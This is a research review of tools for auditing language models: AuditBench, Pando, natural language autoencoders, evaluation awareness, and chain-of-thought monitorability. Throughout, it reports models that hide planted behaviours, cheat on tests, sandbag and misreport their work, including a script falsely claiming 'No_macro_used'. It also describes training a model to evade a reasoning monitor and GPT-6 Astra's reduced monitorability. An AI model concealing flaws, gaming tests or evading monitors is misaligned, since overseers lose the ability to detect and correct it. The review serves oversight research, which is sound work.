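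An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about the audited model's activations in plain language. For example, an auditor might ask what the activations at a certain token represent. The answers are the easiest output to read but may be the hardest to check. Barez and colleagues report that models of this kind often reconstruct the original text and base their explanations on that, which an auditor could do by reading the text.

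### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared these tools, apart from probes, on 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in nearly every conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, some versions favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others insert faults when asked to write a reward function.

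The researchers made four models for each behaviour by varying the training in two ways. They planted the behaviour using either example conversations in which the model displays it or 40,000 invented documents that describe a model displaying it. Many of the resulting models readily admitted the behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore trained them not to, either by having them imitate evasive answers (supervised fine-tuning) or with a method called KTO, which also penalises answers that reveal the behaviour.

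An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, carried out every audit. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how much each tool would help human auditors. The agent could always chat with the audited model and write its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each of the 13 tool configurations, which makes 896 audits per configuration.

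Three of the black-box tools got text out of a model in unusual ways. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no conversation around it. "Scaffolded" versions of these tools had another language model write many different openings, run them all and give the agent the results.

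| Tools available to the agent | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and records of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

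The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. The agent did much worse with honesty steering than with chat alone, and the logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Whether white-box tools helped on average depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the behaviour was planted | How the model learned not to admit it | Effect of white-box tools, averaged over five |
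|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points (40.2% → 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Imitation | Roughly none |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The one gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all from the groups trained by imitation. The best black-box results also call for caution. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of audits on models trained with documents and imitation, but those models had just learned to write documents describing their own behaviour, and text completion prompts them to write more of these. On models trained with conversations and KTO, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

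*AuditBench* also does not measure false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A developer given ten suspicions about a model, with no assurance that any was correct, would still have most of the work to do.

### Why good tools failed to help the auditor

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output on its own contained information about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to make the agent more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

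The agent often didn't use the tool, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the audits where it had plain text completion, it never called the tool. With prefilling, it tended to supply an opening that the audited model would probably have written anyway, which reveals nothing new. Scaffolding helped because the agent no longer had to make these choices.

Having tools also led the agent to rely less on methods that were working. When it could read Petri's records, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those audits it used the questions to pursue ideas from the records, such as self-preservation. It got better at noticing models that defer to mistaken users (41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat alone) but worse at noticing models with a strong concern for animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). Honesty steering hurt the audits more, because steered models often claimed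 faults they didn't have and the agent then investigated them.

Even with good evidence, the agent often failed to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder turned up a closely related feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that got more excited as a conversation went on, but the agent classified the behaviour as sycophancy.

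A more capable agent might avoid the first problem, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The third problem seems harder to fix. A feature about programming formats is easy to connect to test-cheating once somebody has suggested test-cheating, but it also fits hundreds of harmless explanations.

### Better questioning in disguise

A tool's gain over chat alone also doesn't show that auditors need to read activations, as one of the successes in *AuditBench* illustrates. Some of the models had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. For one of them, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. Scaffolded prefilling, which doesn't read activations, found it in 15 of 16. The agent had lacked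 a reason to ask about regulation, and a broad enough set of questions would have given it one.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. If an auditor could have learned about a behaviour by asking, a gain from a white-box tool may only show that the tool led to better questions. They also prove a limit on the gain. Suppose an auditor has a record of questions and answers, and perhaps the model's own explanation of its behaviour, and makes the best possible use of them. Adding a white-box tool can raise the accuracy of the auditor's predictions by at most

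√(I / 2)

where I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output carries about the model's decision beyond everything the auditor already has. If I is 0.005, the gain can't exceed 5 percentage points, and if I is zero, there is no gain. Real auditors fall short of the best possible use, so a tool that adds no information may still help them in practice. In that case, though, a better list of questions could do the same job without access to the model's internals.

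*Pando* controls what an auditor can learn by asking the model. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, such as the price and colour of a car. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. A third of the copies learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong information, and a third were not trained to explain themselves. For each copy, an AI auditor saw ten decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the copy's other decisions.

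| What the auditor saw besides ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked better than any white-box tool. When they were unhelpful or misleading, only the two gradient-based methods helped, by about 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how much the balance between "yes" and "no" would shift if the model's input changed slightly at one point. Relevance patching refines this method. If a small change to the price shifts the balance a lot and a small change to the colour hardly shifts it, the rule probably depends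 on price.

Zhong and colleagues also looked at why the other tools failed. Logit lens scores depended mostly on which piece of information was being scored. Whether the hidden rule used that piece explained only another 2 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 56 per cent for relevance patching. A car's colour, for example, is present in the activations whether or not the rule uses it. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder could detect that the colour was present, but the auditor already knew that from the input.

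Even the gains from gradients are modest, and an auditor could get some of them by making better use of the ten decisions. A simple program with no access to activations searched for rules that fitted the ten decisions, and scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three conditions. Although the program was given the form of the rules, which was an advantage, it came within about three points of relevance patching in the first two conditions and almost matched it in the third. An auditor using relevance patching scored about 10 points higher than one with no tool when both saw only three decisions, but the gap shrank as they saw more. This kind of tool therefore seems most useful when an auditor can't query the model many times.

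In *Pando*, the auditor has to predict a known kind of decision, while in *AuditBench* the auditor has to find out what is wrong with a model. Only two of the interpretability tools described above, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder, were tested in both papers. Both found that these tools helped the auditor little or not at all.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations. An AI investigator picked out surprising responses, then edited the prompts to find what caused them.

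In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with a random-number function. The code returned values from 2 to 11, but 26 of 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Each such experiment supplies a question with a known answer. An AI predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also call an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, which writes a free-text description of an activation, up to five times. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for both models studied and with predictors from three companies. It also did not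 change after another AI system searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools.

The tools' output changed the predictor's answers, but misled it about as much as it helped. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

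Karvonen and colleagues argue that this explains why similar tools had succeeded on planted behaviours. A model with a planted secret word may have that word active where nothing in the conversation relates to it, so an auditor can succeed by looking for whatever is out of place. In the random-number case, nothing was out of place because "max" and "min" were in the prompt, and it was unclear whether they mattered.

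Anyone who can run the model could try the edit and see the result, but the test is a proxy for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised that it was being tested without saying so. The predictor wasn't allowed to steer the model or change its activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. The finding therefore covers only three tools for reading activations and leaves open whether steering or circuit-level methods would do better.

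Defenders of these tools often reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where a tool had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle whether the tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but they show that discoveries made with a tool should be compared with what an auditor would have guessed without it.

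### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Results on planted flaws may not carry over to the models developers want to audit if natural flaws look different inside a model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context, and planted each quirk in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that versions of the same quirk displayed it about equally often, and an auditor who only chatted with these versions would have found them much alike.

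How often the tools identified a planted quirk depended on how the model had been trained. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained directly to show it, but 16.3 per cent of the time in "distilled" models, which learned it by imitating answers from a model that already had it. In another version, the researchers worked the quirk into the preference data that had originally trained the model, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. The quirk in that version was among the hardest to identify in nearly every comparison. Scores also changed with the source of the training examples, even when the quirk and the training method stayed the same. Most of the better results depended on comparing the model with a copy that lacked the quirk, which auditors of a real system may not have.

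A tool's success on one set of planted behaviours is weak evidence that it will find natural ones. For example, the probes that Wen and colleagues tried caught a planted flaw but largely missed the flaws that RLHF had produced. Failure is more informative. Most planted behaviours come from narrow training that tends to leave conspicuous traces, so a tool that misses them would probably miss subtler flaws too.

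However, these benchmarks may overstate the case for white-box tools. Researchers often train their models to hide the planted behaviour, while ordinary training may produce flaws that are easier to notice. In *AuditBench*, the agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion by chat alone, since the models displayed them in ordinary answers. Natural flaws might be easier than planted ones to find by talking to a model and harder to find by reading its activations. The exception would be a system that conceals a flaw competently, and planted, hidden behaviours are the only available test for that case.

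The evidence on planting is limited. The models in *The Model Organism Lottery* had only about a billion parameters, and a planted fondness for submarines is very different from deception. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on many versions of the same behaviour, with its strength held constant, and not relying on the result from any single version.

### Human auditors

Only two studies, with five teams between them, appear to have given interpretability tools to human auditors and scored the auditors' findings. In the first, by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams found a planted objective, which was to produce responses that the reward model used in training would rate highly. Sparse autoencoders were one of several methods the teams used, and four teams are too few to work out how much any one method contributed.

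The second, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), had a single team look for models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. Unlike *AuditBench*, it included models with no planted fault, some of which had harmless oddities such as using double negatives. The team misjudged most of the models. Linear probes correctly flagged one underperforming model, but they also raised false alarms over the harmless oddities, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger group of 25 human auditors, but on records of research projects and without interpretability tools.

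People might do better or worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same tools. An experienced auditor is less likely to forget she has a tool, and may be quicker to connect a feature about programming formats with cheating on tests. But she can't read as much. *AuditBench* ran its sparse autoencoder on 50 prompts and took the top 50 features at each token. If prompts average 20 tokens, that makes 50,000 labels before filtering. She may also trust a fluent answer from an activation oracle too readily, as raters did when Jain and colleagues showed them a fact-checker's verdict instead of its evidence.

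To settle this, researchers could randomly assign auditors to work with or without an interpretability tool, give both groups good black-box tools, and include some models with nothing wrong. If the tool raised success from 35 to 50 per cent, a study would need about 170 audits in each group to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Taylor and colleagues allowed 160 person-hours for the first phase of work on five models, or 32 hours per model. At that rate, 340 audits would take nearly 11,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work for one person. Human auditors also can't repeat a search once they know the answer, although an AI agent can start afresh each time.

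## Examinations of frontier models: reading activations and reasoning

An auditor who searches for a planted behaviour can eventually compare her answer with what the researchers trained into the model. Developers preparing to release a new model don't know which faults it has, if any, so they can only test one piece of evidence against another, including evidence from the model's activations and its chain of thought.

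### How a natural language autoencoder works

The natural language autoencoder, one of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English without being told in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built it at Anthropic and used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, as they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

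The researchers start with three copies of one language model. The first is the target, which they leave unchanged. As it processes a text, they record its activations, h, at one layer and one token. The second copy, the activation verbaliser, receives h in the position where a word would normally go and writes a description of it. The third copy, the activation reconstructor, sees only the description and turns it back into a list of numbers, ĥ. The training loss is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

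loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers train both modules on this loss. The reconstructor outputs numbers, so they can adjust it directly to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser outputs text, so they train it with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

The researchers measure reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained. This is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. For example, if activations differ from their average by a squared distance of 0.5 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

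The loss does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both modules on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Descriptions that read like a train of thought do so partly because the verbaliser learned its style from these summaries.

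They also checked whether the two modules had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French barely affected the reconstructions, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Developers can search the chain of thought for statements such as "this looks like a test", but the recognition may affect the model's behaviour without appearing in the text.

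One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the autoencoder's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the description of each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model's grades on 97 per cent of them.

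| Setting | Transcripts with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |

The first three figures come from *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026), a shorter account of the work. In the coding test, the model never wrote that it was being tested. The measured rate exceeded 5 per cent on ten of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's text contained no mention of a test.

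The comparison with real use is essential because a transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, which magnifies small errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and these errors were independent, about 5 per cent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware from these errors alone. The same rule flagged very few real conversations, so such errors probably don't explain the 16 and 26 per cent figures.

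Nobody can directly check whether the model recognises that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect this recognition. They steered the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and they had Claude rewrite test questions to sound like ordinary requests. For example, a four-option chemistry question became a message from somebody who had just made a compound in the lab. Steering moved the measured recognition rate in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. The more realistic prompts gave equal or lower rates on all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise.

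These results support using the measure to compare tests, but not to estimate how often a model recognises one. On the blackmail test, the autoencoder found less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Recognition can also be fairly innocent. One description counted as showing awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which might mean only that the problem resembled others in the training data. A release decision depends on whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, which is a separate question.

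A developer could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might work this out only when asked, or might not answer honestly. These are reasonable arguments for the autoencoder, but finding out whether it works better than asking would require measuring both.

### Tracing a fault to the training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Anyone reading the output could see the wrong language but not why the model had used it. In one conversation that the model answered in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. These descriptions appeared before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue.

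The researchers then looked for evidence that didn't depend on the descriptions by replacing "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the autoencoder's references to that language appeared well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This made it unlikely that the autoencoder was mentioning languages at random.

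Faulty training examples might have taught the model to look this hard for a user's "real" language. The researchers suspected that some examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, but the people reading them had to think of a defect that would teach the model to do this and decide to search for it. The discovery is strong evidence because the faulty examples exist regardless of what the autoencoder produces. The paper does not say whether Anthropic then removed the examples or retrained the model.

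In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. A second interpretability method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also found that the earlier answer had influenced the output more than the tool's result. However, an overseer still has to rely largely on the descriptions to judge whether the model meant to deceive.

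Automated behavioural tests had already found the calculator problem, and ordinary outputs had revealed the language problem. In both cases the autoencoder helped to explain a fault that people could find without it. For evaluation awareness, however, the autoencoder supplied most of the evidence that there was anything to explain. The same is true of an example from the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The script shows the false claim, but only the descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

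### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the planted objective that Marks and colleagues had asked human teams to find. The objective is to get high scores from reward models. For example, the model adds chocolate to recipes because it was trained on text saying that reward models score this highly. An AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the objective behind this and dozens of other odd habits.

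Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of audits with the autoencoder and in less than 3 per cent with other tools. In a typical success, it got the model to suggest chocolate and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder helped the agent connect the model's odd habits, but the agent did not find significantly more of them.

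The test favoured the autoencoder in two ways. First, the researchers read the layer where earlier work on the same model had found a related feature. An autoencoder for a later layer produced no reward-model terms, and an auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence found inside the model, because the earlier rules had given too little. That change is defensible, but it helps a tool whose output can name the motive in plain English. When the agent could search the documents that had planted the motive, text search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

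### Descriptions that fit an activation but contain false claims

The autoencoder often invents details. While Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training improved the reconstructions.

Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than claims about specific details. A description might correctly place a passage in Korean history but name a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming their claims by other methods. People can't check a claim about what the model was planning against a record, the way they can check a claim about the conversation against its text.

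*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026 draft) argues that the training loss explains part of the problem. The loss rewards a description for distinguishing its activation from other activations, but training never requires telling a true description from a similar false one. A description can therefore identify its activation and still get some details wrong.

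Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn pairs of descriptions back into activations and recorded which came closer to the original activation. The activation's own description came closer in all 320 comparisons with a description from a different conversation. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to a false one, the unaltered description came closer only 60.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 47 to 73 per cent), which could be chance.

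Changing one token moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Most of the movement was neither towards the true activation nor away from it, so a false claim increased the error by only 0.06 degrees, compared with nearly 24 degrees for a description of another conversation. This changes the loss so little that training puts almost no pressure on the model to correct the claim.

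The study tested one released autoencoder for a 7-billion-parameter model, and no person judged the descriptions. It also assumed that the original descriptions were true. If an original claim was already false, the judge had no basis for preferring it to the changed version, which would push the result towards 50 per cent. The changed claims were about the conversation, which a person could have read directly. Claims about the model's own processing, where people need the most help, remain untested. Denamganaï suggests adding matched false descriptions to the training, so that the modules have to reject them.

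The amount of text the autoencoder generates also limits how much people can check. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens. Auditors have to choose which tokens to describe, and can miss what matters, as the blackmail test showed.

### Visibility, faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is much easier to read than activations because the model has already written it in words. But an overseer needs to know more than what it says. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several properties that people often treat as one.

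In the earlier example, an AI agent proposes to delete 40,000 customer accounts. Its reasoning is visible if the engineer can read it, and faithful if its stated reasons, such as that people who never log in are no longer customers, reflect the computation that led to the proposal. The agent's behaviour is monitorable if someone who reads the reasoning and the proposal can detect bad deletions more accurately than a simple baseline would. The reasoning the engineer sees may be a summary, since some providers show one in place of the raw text. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove hesitation and backtracking that would have helped the reader judge how confident to be.

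In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should preserve readable reasoning so that monitors can use it, and call this opportunity "fragile". They treat tests of faithfulness as a proxy for monitorability. Li and colleagues reply that evidence for one does not establish the other, and describe a case where reasoning is faithful but not monitorable and a case of the reverse.

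In the first case, a model analysed programs for security flaws. Changing its activations along a direction associated with identifying a flaw altered its verdict on 15 of 59 programs, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the stated step influenced the answer. Three AI judges then read the program, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict exactly matched the human label 42 per cent of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have scored 53 per cent. In one example, all three judges accepted a claimed memory overflow. Two human reviewers rejected it because the functions involved all stop at the same character, so the overflow could not occur. An independent expert given the same material agreed with the original human labels far more often than the AI judges did.

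In the second case, a monitor could detect whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. The monitor's success was therefore no evidence that the reasoning had helped. Seven analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change in the answer.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test. First, the model may justify an answer it had already reached. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Second, the model may need to write text to compute the answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. Researchers can alter the text to see whether the answer depends on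 it. Third, the model may encode information in its exact choice of words. If so, replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase that has the same meaning should make the model's answers worse.

To measure monitorability, developers compare a monitor that sees only a model's actions with one that also reads its reasoning. Suppose the first catches 60 of 100 harmful actions. If the second catches 85, reading the reasoning has helped catch 25 more. If it catches only 62, the reasoning adds almost nothing to oversight, even though the monitor can read it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish such comparisons, Anthropic most recently for Claude Opus 5.5. Davies and Bearman caution that the companies use different tasks and measures, so readers can't rank their models from these reports.

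### Which steps matter

An overseer who has to read several hundred steps of reasoning would like to find the few that decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered and then asked whether anyone could tell from the text. They stopped a model's reasoning before a given step and let the model finish 50 times, then did the same just after the step. The step's importance is the change in how often the model reached its original answer:

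importance = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before it)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that both look like routine checking. The first, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", had no effect. The second came later and suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent because it uncovered a wrong sign.

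With 50 samples, an estimate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so Du and colleagues counted a step as important only if they found a lasting shift over neighbouring steps. Such steps were fairly rare. Sufficiently capable AI judges found them better than a simple baseline did, but scored well below the maximum possible given the noise. Training a judge for the task helped a lot when the model's final answer was wrong and much less when it was right.

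The same measurements show that the written reasoning sometimes contributes little to the answer. The smallest model was already likely to reach the correct answer at the first step in 24 per cent of responses with its extended reasoning mode off, and in 61 per cent with it on. A person checking those responses might read a long argument that had little effect on the answer. The models had only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and mostly solved mathematics problems, so the proportions may differ for larger models and other tasks.

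Activations may contain some of the missing information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) measured the importance of reasoning steps differently, by removing them. It reports that a probe could identify important steps before the model had written the next ones, while the text alone was not enough to judge importance accurately. If this holds for larger models, such probes would meet Zhong and colleagues' standard for white-box tools, which is to tell an auditor something she could not have learned from the text.

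### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A correct answer can also make the reasoning behind it look better than it is. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. On problems like those in training, correct answers almost always came with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of correct answers had an invalid step in their reasoning. More than half of those flawed solutions passed every check of grammar and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

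The researchers also trained models on problems paired with reasoning from different problems. These models still answered 82 per cent of familiar problems correctly, though mostly the short ones, and never produced valid reasoning. A correct answer is therefore not enough reason to trust the steps. Invalid reasoning doesn't prove that the text misrepresents the model's computation, however, since the computation might contain the same mistake.

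Giving the reader the correct answer may not help them notice faulty reasoning when a solution's final answer is right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight AI monitors look for reasoning errors in 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. The monitors' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on faulty and sound solutions) rose from 63.7 per cent without the correct answer to 79.6 per cent with it. The improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, and there was no evidence of a gain on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

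The researchers then gave the monitors faulty solutions and told them that the wrong answers in those solutions were correct, which lowered the rate at which the monitors reported errors by 66 percentage points. When the researchers supplied a wrong answer alongside a sound solution, the rate rose by 58 points, and the monitors usually attributed the error to a particular step in the reasoning. The monitors were evidently comparing the answers first and then choosing a step to label as the mistake.

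People find it hard to locate errors too. In a pilot, pairs of human annotators agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 per cent of the time on the first faulty step. Overseers may therefore be more reliable at judging whether reasoning is sound than at saying where it fails. The pilot covered only 18 solutions, and it measured agreement, not how often the annotators were right.

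### GPT-6 Astra

Developers now report that the chain of thought is becoming less useful to monitors. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) followed the training of the OpenAI models o3 and GPT-5.1 and found no material loss of monitorability on average. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chain of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell.

In September 2026, the system card for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card also states that Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths, even when the monitor had full context. Shorter outputs therefore probably do not explain the whole decrease.

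The card, as quoted by Davies and Bearman, says that the set of tasks Astra can complete without writing any reasoning "is greatly expanded", and that its ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought is "substantially higher" than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gizmodo quotes a finding from one evaluation that telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Less text gives a monitor less to read, and greater control makes it less safe to assume that the written reasoning is an unedited by-product of the work.

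OpenAI replies that the evidence that Astra could evade its monitors comes largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. The company says it has seen no sign of reasoning concealed in unrelated text, and it reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so in ordinary use. But the reassurance depends on tests of behaviour, which evaluation awareness can undermine. In a clarification added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 9, OpenAI concedes that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and advises reading the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

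OpenAI knew of these findings when it released the model. Davies and Bearman infer that publishing such results may not be enough to make a company keep its models monitorable. The trend extends to Google DeepMind, which describes its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but adds that its reasoning remains legible and informative. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning, because without it nobody outside the companies can check these claims.

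### How training can spoil a reading

Penalising a model in training for reasoning that reveals misconduct can teach it to hide the misconduct, because it can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by writing something else. Suppose a program that cheats on its tests earns 1 point, while honest attempts succeed 40 per cent of the time and earn an average of 0.4. If developers subtract 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, open cheating earns 0 and honest work 0.4, but cheating with harmless-looking reasoning still earns 1. If the model ever cheats while writing harmless-looking reasoning, training will make that behaviour more common.

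Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deliberately created this problem by training a model to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. At the checkpoint they chose, 86.3 per cent of its programs passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the monitor caught only 1.4 per cent of these. A developer who saw so few alarms could have concluded that the penalty was working.

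As a precaution, developers can hide the chain of thought from the graders that set the reward, so that they score only the final output. In the example, cheating then earns 1 point whether or not the model conceals it, so concealment brings no extra reward. This does not stop the cheating, but it gives people a better chance of finding it in the reasoning and correcting the tests that rewarded it. Anwar and colleagues describe protecting the chain of thought from direct pressure as current practice, and OpenAI calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research programme.

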